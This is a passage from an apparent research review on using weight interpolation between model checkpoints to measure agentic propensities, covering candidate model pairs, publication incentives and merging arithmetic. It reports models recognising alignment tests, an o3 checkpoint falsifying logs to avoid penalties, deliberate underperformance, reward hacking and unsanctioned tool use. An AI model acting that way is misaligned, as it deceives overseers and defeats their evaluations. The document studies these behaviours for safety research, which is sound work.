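Research on interpolating between public models is active, so a shortage of model pairs cannot fully explain why agentic propensities are seldom measured. Wu and colleagues downloaded the official Qwen3 weights, and a researcher interested in propensity could have started from the same files. Direct interpolation requires only the weights of the two models, while most other merging methods also require those of their common ancestor.

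Researchers can isolate a training stage with Olmo 3's checkpoints, which the Qwen3 pair doesn't allow. Alparslan and colleagues used these checkpoints to study how a disposition changes, as did Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. Neither study mixed any weights. Public pairs of checkpoints from before and after agentic RL are much harder to find, and this shortage could well explain why that stage in particular lacks studies.

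Expense is probably not the main obstacle, because researchers did not start by giving mixtures the cheap tests. Running Alparslan and colleagues' 76 prompts once on nine mixtures would take 684 responses. Wu and colleagues generated 1,920 responses per model on AIME'25 alone, or about 44 million tokens at the Thinking model's average response length. Some groups can afford agentic tests too, since Zheng and colleagues ran mixtures through coding tasks of up to 72 turns.

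Propensity tests take a lot of labour to build. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments and had to revise them until some appeared. Even then, many models never misbehaved in a given environment. By contrast, researchers measuring accuracy can use an existing benchmark with an automatic answer check. Järviniemi and colleagues have released their code and transcripts, so the next group will have less to build.

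### What merging research rewards

Interpolation is a form of model merging, which researchers study because it produces useful models with little compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as an efficient alternative to full retraining and notes that merged models have topped public leaderboards. Work on reasoning models has similar aims. Lan and colleagues present merging as a way to tune reasoning efficiency with little compute, and the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) reports that merging can shorten answers by up to 55% while preserving their quality.

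*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) merges a base model with a reasoning model, giving each layer its own λ, and tries to keep the reasoning skill while suppressing the tendency to write at length. This goal has the same form as the safety researcher's hope of dilution, and the experiment would be about agentic propensity if it targeted unsanctioned actions instead of long answers. But answer length is easy to measure by counting tokens, and a model that uses fewer tokens is cheaper to run.

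Merging researchers can also show success by beating other methods on a benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, interpolation at λ = 0.8 beat the best of four other merging methods by 10.9 points on AIME'25. A study that measures a propensity curve usually has no rival method to beat, and it produces a usable model only if dilution works. This difference may steer researchers away from measuring propensities, but that is an inference, because the papers explain why the researchers care about efficiency but not why they left out other outcomes.

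Merging researchers do consider safety. Song and Zheng treat alignment as one of the three main reasons to merge models, alongside capability and efficiency. *AlignMerge* (2025) tries to preserve a safety-trained model's caution when merging it with a more useful one, and examines the merged model's answers to harmful, dual-use and benign prompts. Hu and colleagues ran their sweep of toxicity and hazardous-knowledge scores as a check in an appendix. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) recommends, also in an appendix, evaluating merged models for safety before deployment. But the tests in *AlignMerge* and in Hu and colleagues' appendix measure what a model writes or knows, not what it does with tools.

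### How much safety research is about dispositions

Conference papers show a similar pattern across safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and found that the share about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* took a similar approach to 55,794 papers from three of the same conferences, and found a rise from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The table shows how many safety papers each study assigned to some of the main topics.

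| Topic | Silva | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 | 657 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to expose failures) | 422 | 286 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 3 | 5 |

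Scheming and deception, the topic closest to agentic propensities, accounts for 0.6% of the safety papers in the first count and 1.5% in the second. Researchers may have an incentive to favour safety topics with established methods and automatic scoring, and about 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count rely on automated metrics. This explanation fits better than the broader claim that conferences do not reward safety research, which is hard to argue because safety research as a whole has grown.

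The two counts are not fully independent, because the conferences overlap and both counts used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts. Each paper also received only one main topic, so a propensity experiment in a paper on alignment training would not be counted. Neither count covers work that appeared only as a preprint, report or blog post, such as Bharadwaj and Kirk's forum post. The counts are therefore better evidence of what conferences accept than of how much propensity research exists.

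Companies seem to give safety at least as much attention as universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 20% of corporate papers on generative AI (255 of 1,272), compared with 14% of academic ones (438 of 3,140). But research on the safety of agents was "notably absent" from the companies' output. The data end in March 2025, before most of the agentic studies discussed here.

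There is little evidence about funding. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is meant to drive public and private investment in safety research generally. A search found no funding call specifically for propensity measurement, but general grants may well cover it. In the three-conference count, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy and 10 credited the next philanthropic funder on the list, so Open Philanthropy's priorities could have a large effect.

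### Null results

A propensity study can easily end without a clear finding. If the rate of unsanctioned actions is near zero at every λ, either the models have little propensity for such actions or the environment didn't elicit them, and the rates alone cannot show which. A researcher who expects this outcome has a reason to choose another project.

Researchers do publish negative results on related questions. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, trained another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and left the third without either. They then gave all three the same reasoning training. The three had similar average scores on agentic tests, which included opportunities to break rules secretly. OpenAI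 published these as "early negative results". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which had only four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition, also reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models against the wider misalignment that can follow reward hacking.

Null results can therefore reach the public, but these two examples are little evidence of how many never do. Both also tested a proposed remedy, and knowing that a remedy fails is useful. A flat propensity curve may be harder to publish because it offers no such practical lesson.

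### Comparing the three explanations

The missing experiment on Olmo 3 helps separate the explanations. The checkpoints are public and the prompts are cheap to run, so neither a shortage of model pairs nor cost explains its absence very well. Incentives explain it better, though they could explain almost any gap. The idea may also be too new. Olmo 3 dates from 2025 and the instrumental-reasoning study of its checkpoints from 2026, so researchers have had little time to combine the two.

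A better test of why these studies are rare would come if a developer released checkpoints from before and after agentic RL and someone supplied ready-made environments for them. Propensity studies should follow fairly quickly if the main obstacles were expense and a lack of checkpoint pairs, but if incentives matter more, researchers will mostly use the new pair to make cheaper or more accurate agents.

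### Who holds the checkpoints

Developers can watch behaviour change during training in a way that outsiders cannot. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a period of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning during the training of its o3 model. Over that period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model recognised, in its written reasoning, that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. Schoen and colleagues had reported the rise in 2025, using tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for scheming. In many of the test environments, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high over the same training.

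In the midtraining study, OpenAI also tracked its models during reinforcement learning, and scores improved on every chat-based alignment test except one about blackmail. The direction of change differed between the two studies, so a researcher should not assume that moving back toward an earlier checkpoint makes a model safer.

Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of o3 or mix the model's checkpoints, because OpenAI has not released the weights. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent.

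Developers also decide which results to publish, and evidence that a company's training made its agent less trustworthy would be embarrassing. But the o3 results suggest that embarrassment does not always prevent publication. In one scenario, OpenAI pushed the model to pursue a goal and gave it a chance to falsify logs to avoid penalties. The checkpoint from late in this training took misaligned actions in 95.2% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the deployed model. OpenAI did not publish only results that improved by deployment, since it also reported a test of deliberate underperformance in which the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% by then.

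A developer with saved checkpoints needs mixtures less, because it can test the actual model from each saved point in training. Outsiders could use mixtures instead of the missing checkpoints, but they would still need the models from the start and end of training, and for agentic RL they usually lack the earlier one. This probably explains part of why such measurements are rare, although that is an inference from who holds which weights.

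### Cheaper ways to study propensity

Researchers can often study propensity without mixing models, most simply by comparing finished ones, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with 23 models and 628,653 samples. They warn that differences in propensity between models are particularly hard to interpret because the models also differ in capability, training methods and awareness of their situation. Mixtures of a matched pair have the same architecture and training history up to a known stage, which removes some of these differences, but not the difference in capability.

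Testing released checkpoints is a stronger substitute. Bharadwaj and Kirk ran 444 safety prompts eight times each on Olmo checkpoints from pretraining through RLVR, and recorded how often the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. Such mentions were rare after pretraining (about 1.2% of reasoning texts) and common during SFT. The rate fell sharply after DPO, then grew about 1.5-fold during RLVR. They could also look for causes in the published training data. On 6,735 safety prompts that SFT and DPO shared, 21% of the SFT example responses mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses.

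This design is better than interpolation for finding out which training stage is responsible, because every point on the curve is a model that training produced. But it requires the developer to release those checkpoints, and it doesn't show whether a mixture would keep the skill and lose the disposition.

A third option is to steer activations by adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* applies this to shutdown. The method needs only one model, and many researchers have the relevant skills, since 38% of the safety papers in Silva's count analyse models' internals. Steering can show that an internal pattern affects a behaviour, but it can't by itself show that reinforcement learning put the pattern there. Mixing the weights of a matched pair, by contrast, varies exactly the weight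 changes that a training stage made.

### Whether a mixture stands for a real model

Some researchers may avoid interpolation because they doubt that a mixture corresponds to any model anyone would train. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this doubt some support. It compares the main direction of the weight changes at an early and a later checkpoint, on a scale where 1 means the directions match. In a run without reward hacking, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across nearly all parts of the network. In a run with reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower.

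If that holds generally, the training path deviates most from a straight line in the runs that matter most for safety. For example, if a model learns to solve tasks in the first half of training and to cheat in the second, the real halfway checkpoint has not learned to cheat, but the mixture at λ = 0.5 contains half of each change.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of data in a model's fine-tuning from only its first and last weights. It uses 15 mixtures of the two as "pseudo-checkpoints" in place of the real ones. With the language model BERT, a predictor trained on straight-line mixtures had an average error of 0.047 in the estimated proportions, compared with 0.074 for one trained on real checkpoints. Mixtures can evidently preserve useful information about training, but they may still behave quite differently from real checkpoints.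 The experiments also covered only BERT and GPT-2, two small older models, and involved no reinforcement learning.

Developers already make mixtures of models. Moonshot AI averaged a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the result used tokens more efficiently with little loss of performance. Anyone who deploys such a model needs to know how it behaves, whether or not training could have produced it. That question matters more to researchers who use mixtures to reconstruct how a disposition arose. They should compare the mixtures with real training checkpoints wherever those exist.

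## Choosing the two endpoint models

The choice of endpoints determines what an interpolation study can show. Few public model pairs differ only in reinforcement learning, and even fewer differ only in reinforcement learning with tools. Meta's Code World Model appears to be the best public candidate. Olmo 3 is cheaper to run and better documented, but its reinforcement learning did not involve tools.

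### What a suitable pair needs

The later model's training should have started from the earlier model's weights, so that the difference between their weights is exactly the change that this training made. Researchers can often mix the weights of two models that share only an ancestor, but the difference between those models combines the changes from two separate courses of training.

The endpoints should differ by a single known training stage, because a behaviour may change at one stage and not at another. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far chat models adapt their English to the user's. On their scale, 0 means no adaptation and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the users' requests do. OLMo-2-7B's score for matching British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO, and was 0.060 after RLVR.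 A researcher with only the base and final models could easily have attributed the fall to reinforcement learning, although it happened before RLVR.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in repeated games between copies of the same model. Letting players see the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after later preference or reward training. The effect therefore grew by about 10 points in total, 7 of which had appeared by the end of SFT.

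The endpoints also need the same architecture, because the mixing formula pairs each weight with the weight in the same position in the other model. They also need the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. That number picks out the token's row in a table of weights. In Qwen3-8B, the table has 151,936 rows of 4,096 weights, or about 622 million weights in total. If row 5,000 stood for "permission" in one model and "delete" in the other, the average of the two rows would represent neither word. When one endpoint was trained directly from the other, the architecture and tokenizer normally match, unless the developer added tokens along the way.

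To study agents, the researcher should choose a model whose reinforcement learning included tasks with tools, and should know which behaviors it rewarded. Training that also rewards safe responses may reduce unsanctioned actions while it improves skills, so the comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding task success. The earlier model should already be able to operate the tools, or its low rate of unsanctioned actions will reflect incompetence. An SFT or DPO model is therefore usually a better starting point than a base model.

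Finally, the researcher needs to be able to run the models and have permission to modify them. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory and a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB. Either fits on one 80 GB data-centre GPU, although the larger one leaves little working memory for long agent runs. The licences of both endpoints matter, since a mixture derives from both.

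### How scarce matched pairs are

Huang and colleagues note that for the vast majority of released models, the public can obtain only the base and final weights. Kou and colleagues assembled ten lineages in which every stage of post-training is public: four sizes of OLMo 2, two sizes of OLMo 3, two sizes of Tülu 2, one size of Tülu 3, and Zephyr. Tülu 2 and Zephyr stop at DPO. The other seven lineages include reinforcement learning, and all seven come from the Allen Institute for AI.

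Liu and colleagues used seven model lineages, each with a base model, an SFT model and a later checkpoint. The later checkpoint came from DPO in four lineages, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and from reinforcement learning in the other three, InternLM2-7B, DeepSeekMath-7B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, but used stage-by-stage checkpoints for only two.

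None of these researchers tried to count every matched pair, so others surely exist. But two groups that needed checkpoints from each stage ended up using several of the same model families, which suggests that there are few to choose from. The table compares the pairs most relevant to agentic propensities. Its last column gives the memory needed to hold one mixture's weights at two bytes per weight.

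| λ = 0 → λ = 1 | Training between them | Reinforcement learning with tools? | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Siblings, trained separately | No | 1,342 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base → R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | No | 1,342 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base → V4-Flash | All post-training, ending in distillation | Yes, but in the teacher models | 568 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base → Qwen3-8B | All post-training, mainly distillation | Not directly | 16 |
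| Olmo 3 Base 7B → RL-Zero 7B | RLVR only | No | 14 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, DPO → final | RLVR only | None listed | 14 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B → Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | More RLVR | No | 64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO → final | RLVR only | No | 16 |
| Code World Model, SFT → final | Reinforcement learning only | Yes | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B → community terminal agent | Reinforcement learning only | Yes | 16 |

### DeepSeek

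*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, that DeepSeek built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using tasks in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. For R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of conversational examples, then ran reinforcement learning, more SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning.

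The chat model DeepSeek-V3 came from the same base model through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 are therefore siblings, and the difference between them is

θ(R1) − θ(V3) = [θ(R1) − θ(V3-Base)] − [θ(V3) − θ(V3-Base)].

Moving from V3 to R1 adds R1's post-training and removes V3's. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in V3 and 0.9 in R1. It falls by 0.4 from λ = 0 to λ = 1, but R1's training lowered it by only 0.1. The other 0.3 comes from undoing V3's training. If unsanctioned actions became more common along this path, the cause could be R1's reinforcement learning or the loss of restraint that V3 had learned.

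Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero avoids this problem. Only reinforcement learning separates the two models, and it raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The reward contained nothing about safety or human preferences. This pair is probably the cleanest large-scale public example of what rewarding correct answers does to a base model.

V3-Base and R1-Zero are a poor pair for agentic tests, however. V3-Base was not trained as an assistant, and R1-Zero followed instructions on only 46.6% of IFEval prompts, compared with 83.3% for R1. DeepSeek also lists endless repetition among R1-Zero's problems. Guo and colleagues say that even R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that they did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. In a live environment, most mixtures would probably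 fail before they could misuse anything. Written scenarios, such as the prompts that Alparslan and colleagues used, would suit this pair better.

Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models. If a mixture near λ = 0 behaves like an assistant, some of that behaviour may come from such text.

The R1 pipeline contains a better pair. Dev3 is DeepSeek's name for the model just before the final round of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 steps included general instructions and rewards for helpful and harmless responses, which came partly from a safety scorer trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. A researcher with Dev3, the checkpoint at step 1,300 and R1 could measure the effect of the reasoning rewards separately from the effect of the preference and safety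 rewards. But the public release includes R1 and not the two intermediate models.

Size would be an obstacle in any case. At two bytes per weight, one mixture with 671 billion parameters takes 1,342 GB. Holding the weights alone would require 17 GPUs with 80 GB each, which in practice means three servers of eight GPUs. At one byte per weight, the mixture takes 671 GB, still slightly more than the 640 GB on one such server. OSS Report's *DeepSeek R1* lists the released files at 688.6 GB, which is consistent with one byte per weight plus some additional material. The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but which ones it uses varies by token, so all 671 billion must be available. Storing nine mixtures at two bytes per weight would take about 12 TB.

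DeepSeek's later models are more agentic but less suitable as matched pairs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Flash model with 284 billion parameters and a Pro model with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It then trained one unified model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities its teachers assign to them.

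DeepSeek offers the base and finished versions of both V4 sizes, under the permissive MIT licence according to its model card. A researcher could therefore mix V4-Flash-Base with V4-Flash, but the difference between them would include everything V4-Flash learned from all its teacher models. Isolating agentic RL would require the agent specialist from before and after its reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek released neither version.

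*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the same sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, with many more synthetic agent tasks. It evaluates a base version but links only to the finished model. The model is also larger, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in an added memory component, so a mixture would take about 1.5 TB at two bytes per weight.

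### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes base models, hybrids that can answer directly or reason first, and the later Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 models. Wu et al. and Lan et al. mixed Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 models, which are siblings like V3 and R1. A base model and the hybrid that Alibaba made from it seem a better choice.

Whether comparing a Qwen3 base model with its hybrid version tests reinforcement learning depends on the model's size. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes two routes from base model to hybrid. The two largest models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through SFT and reinforcement learning. The smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plus a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, were trained mainly by distillation from larger models.

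Distillation may copy the teacher's habits, including any that reinforcement learning produced. But nobody rewarded the student for completing tasks, and those habits could weaken or disappear in the transfer. If Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B showed the same propensity, reinforcement learning might have had no effect on the teacher, or the effect might have been lost in distillation. A higher propensity in Qwen3-8B would be almost as ambiguous, since the student may have copied behaviour that the teacher learned from SFT.

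The larger models would be more informative, but Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3-32B has no released base model. A base model would only partly solve the problem, because the two endpoints would still differ by SFT as well as RL.

Other Qwen generations have the same gap. Zheng and colleagues wanted to start reinforcement learning from an SFT reasoning version of Qwen-2.5-7B, but none was public, so they fine-tuned the base model on two public datasets of worked solutions in mathematics and programming. For the newer Qwen3.5, Kou and colleagues compared base and finished models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The base models are evidently available, but Kou and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training as a whole.

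Other developers have filled part of the gap by post-training a Qwen base model and publishing checkpoints from different stages. Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which Liu and colleagues used, starts from a Qwen3 base model and has one checkpoint after SFT and another after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These form a matched pair at a convenient size, but the reinforcement learning rewards responses that people prefer rather than an agent's success at finishing a task.

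### Olmo 3 and 3.1

The Allen Institute released the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 as well as the final model from each training stage, so a researcher can choose which stage to study. The release also includes the training data and code, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows modification. Four kinds of model pair are worth considering.

RL-Zero gives the most direct view of reinforcement learning from a base model. The institute trained 7-billion-parameter versions on mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general tasks and a mixture of these. All start from the same base model, so a researcher can pair each version with it and compare the effects of different rewards. Olmo 3.1 added new mathematics and code versions. None of these tasks involves operating tools.

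Here too, the starting model is not purely a base model, because Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the second phase of base training to prepare it for post-training. This may help the mixtures near λ = 0 follow a task, but it also means that earlier training had already shaped how the model carries out instructions before reinforcement learning began.

Alparslan and colleagues tested the Think models from before and after RLVR. The starting model in this pair is more capable. The RLVR rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Chat has no simple correct answer, so some of the training went beyond strictly verifiable tasks.

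For an agentic test, the Instruct line looks more suitable. Ettinger and colleagues built its SFT data partly around function calling, in which a model requests an action from outside software in a fixed format. They then added multi-turn conversations to the DPO data. RLVR came last, so both the DPO model and the final model should be able to call tools. The Instruct models also answer without long reasoning, so rollouts take less compute, but the researcher has less text for judging whether an agent understood a rule.

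Comparing this pair can show whether rewarding a model on short tasks without tools changes what it does when it later has tools. This question is narrower than the one about agentic RL, so a flat propensity curve would be useful evidence only about that kind of reward.

The institute produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B, so comparing the two shows the effect of more reinforcement learning on a model that has already had some. This comparison could reveal a disposition that appears only late in training, but the curve may be flat for one that appears early, because both endpoints will already have it.

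### Tülu 3, Apertus and Code World Model

Tülu 3 is an earlier open post-training project from the Allen Institute. Its 8-billion-parameter version starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and has public checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The DPO and final models form a matched pair, again without agentic RL. The pair is mainly useful for replicating the Olmo measurements, because its base model comes from a different developer. If the Olmo and Tülu curves had the same shape, that shape would be less likely to result from something peculiar to Olmo's pretraining.

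Apertus is another family of fully open models, but its first generation is harder to recommend because it is much weaker. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, the 70-billion-parameter instruct model scored 0.3% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on IFEval, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6% and 93.8%. A model this weak may not be able to do the tasks that offer a shortcut. A later version such as Apertus 1.5 would be worth using if its developers published weights from immediately before and after reinforcement learning with tools. If they published only a base model and a finished model, the results would be ambiguous in the same way as Qwen's.

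Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's FAIR laboratory, comes closest to meeting all the criteria. It was trained partly on records of what programs do when they run. According to Meta's 2025 report, its reinforcement learning covered coding, mathematics and multi-step software engineering, where the model acts in an environment and receives the results. Meta released checkpoints from before SFT, after SFT and after reinforcement learning. The last two are a public matched pair whose training included agentic coding.

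The pair has drawbacks. The reinforcement learning mixed reasoning tasks with agentic ones, so comparing the two models cannot show how much of a change came from the agentic tasks. The earlier training data included records of agents at work, so some agentic habits may already be present at λ = 0. Meta also limits the weights to non-commercial research, which suits an academic study better than a company's.

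Zheng and colleagues' experience with CWM suggests checking first whether the starting model can use the required tool-call format. Their runs started from CWM's SFT model, but for the tool-use setting they first had to teach it their format through two rounds of rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and fine-tuning the model on the successful ones.

A researcher who mixes Meta's released checkpoints cannot make the same repair to the SFT model alone, because the repaired model would no longer be the final model's ancestor. It is safer to choose a scaffold whose format both models can already use, and to test both models' use of it on harmless tasks before building any mixtures.

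### Community runs with tools

Individuals have also started to publish agents they trained from Qwen3-8B. One of these, *qwen3-8b seta-agent57 iter 0000271*, comes from a June 2026 run on terminal and software engineering tasks. The model could take up to 10 turns per task, and the reward depended on the share of unit tests that passed. Training started from Qwen3-8B rather than its base model, so agentic RL is the only stage between the endpoints.

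The published settings include nearly everything a researcher would want to know about the training, including the exact command that launched it. According to these settings, the model received a small bonus, on top of the task reward, for reaching situations unlike those it had met before. This bonus could encourage an agent to explore files and accounts that its task does not require, which is close to the propensity under study. If unsanctioned access rose with λ, the researcher could not tell whether rewarding task success or rewarding exploration had caused the increase. The same person has published an earlier run without the bonus, which may be the better endpoint.

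The run was also unstable. The average pass rate in the training log rose from 10.6% at the start to 51.9% at step 40, fell to 24.5% at step 120 and reached 54.0% at step 260. No rollouts completed after about step 280, which effectively ended the run. Each step covered only eight tasks, so some of these swings may reflect which tasks came up. Even so, a researcher should measure competence at both endpoints on a fixed set of tasks rather than rely on the reported peak. The files also need converting before ordinary software can load them.

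Qwen3-8B, the earlier endpoint, learned from larger models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its mixtures with the terminal agent can therefore show what the additional agentic training did, but not what a model with no influence from reinforcement learning would be like.

### Training a new pair

A researcher should train a new pair when the question depends on a detail of the reward that no public pair isolates, such as whether the reward ignores permission. Training a new pair is also the best option if the study needs frequent checkpoints from agentic RL to compare with the mixtures.

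The DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct is a good starting point, because its function-calling skills and full training history are known. The SFT version of CWM is a stronger agent but costs more to train. The researcher would save the starting weights of either model, run reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools, and save checkpoints regularly. A second run with a different reward but the same tasks and settings would show which changes depend on the reward and which come from agentic practice in general.

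The training does not require a large cluster. The terminal agent's run used one server with eight H200 GPUs, four for training and four for generating rollouts. A week on such a server is 1,344 GPU-hours, or about $2,700 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for the older H100. Post-training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would be about 221,000 GPU-hours and $440,000 if every GPU was busy throughout. That total covers SFT, DPO and repeated runs to choose settings, as well as RL.

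Repeating the training matters as much as its scale. Kou and colleagues ran DPO four times from the released OLMo-2-1B SFT model, with added preference pairs meant to make it adapt to users' dialects. This tendency rose above the control in all four runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027, so the largest effect was almost four times the smallest. If agentic RL varies as much, a disposition could look strong in one pair of models when most runs would produce a weak one. A developer's public pair has the same limitation, but a researcher who trains a new pair can repeat the run.

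The main drawback of a home-made pair is its lack of realism. By step 271 the terminal agent had trained on roughly 17,000 rollouts, assuming 64 per step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. An agentic rollout can contain several responses, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the gap is still very large. A disposition that emerges only after extensive training could easily be absent from a home-made pair, and a flat curve would then be weak evidence about commercial agents.

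A researcher can produce a stronger effect by rewarding the model whenever a prohibited shortcut works. This is a good way to test whether mixing can dilute a disposition that is definitely there. It is less informative about whether ordinary agentic RL creates such dispositions, because the researcher has deliberately built the incentive into the training. The disposition might also be unusually easy to dilute if a short, narrow training run produced it. I would therefore test CWM's public pair first, then train a new pair to explain the results.

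## Building the intermediate models and checking them

Mixing two checkpoints takes only a few lines of code, but careless rounding alone can create a sudden threshold midway along the path. Even correct code can produce a mixture too damaged to work as an agent. Researchers therefore have to check both the arithmetic and the resulting models before measuring any propensity.

### The merging procedure

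A model's files hold its weights as named tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compare the tensor names and shapes in the two endpoints. Every name should appear in both with the same shape. One harmless mismatch arises in models that use the same table for reading and producing tokens, because some software saves that table once and some saves it twice.
2. Compare the tokenizers entry by entry, including the special tokens that mark events such as a tool call. If training added tokens, the later model has rows with no counterpart in the earlier one. The simplest solution is to keep those rows unchanged at every λ and report it.
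3. Convert both sets of weights to 32-bit numbers.
4. Compute (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ for each tensor.
5. Save every mixture with the same settings, tokenizer and chat template (the markers that show the model who is speaking).
6. Build λ = 0 and λ = 1 with the same code and compare them with the downloaded endpoints.

Converting 16-bit numbers to 32 bits loses nothing, so weights calculated as (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ should match the originals exactly at λ = 0 and λ = 1. The formula θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) is algebraically equivalent but can be off by a tiny rounding error at λ = 1. The researcher should also run the rebuilt and original endpoints on a few dozen prompts, always taking the most likely token. Different responses would reveal a wrong tokenizer or template that comparing weights would miss. Neither test detects errors that occur only between the endpoints, so it is worth checking a few weights at λ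 = 0.5 by hand.

The template matters most when the earlier endpoint is a base model. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen base models on mathematics with and without a chat template, and all five were less accurate with it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, while the average response grew from about 3,200 tokens to 22,400. A mixture near such a base model might write endlessly because of the template, even if the mixing did no damage.

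### Small updates and 16-bit rounding

Developers usually release weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) explains that BF16 has only 7 bits for a number's digits (the mantissa), so the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number. Between 0.5 and 1, it can represent only multiples of 1/256, or about 0.0039. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the general rule that BF16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

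Suppose reinforcement learning moved one weight from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next value BF16 can represent. At λ = 0.25 the correct mixture is about 0.50098, which BF16 rounds down to 0.5, so the saved weight includes none of the change. At λ = 0.75 it is about 0.50293, which BF16 rounds up to 0.50390625, so the saved weight includes all of it.

Every weight that moved by exactly one step switches from its old value to its new one at λ = 0.5. If many weights moved by one step, the network would change abruptly near the middle of the path, and a researcher could mistake this for a propensity suddenly appearing.

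Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because it moves weights slowly. Common optimizers move a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate in Xu and colleagues' RLVR runs was 0.000001. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes, which would take about 80 steps in the same direction at that rate. At Zheng and colleagues' learning rate, it would take more than 500 steps.

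Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up. The BF16 weight stays the same until the copy crosses a rounding boundary. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls this effect weight sticking. *The Path Not Taken* found that RLVR consistently left many more BF16 weights unchanged than SFT did. A released pair may therefore lack some of the changes reinforcement learning made to the 32-bit copy, and converting the files back to 32 bits cannot restore them.

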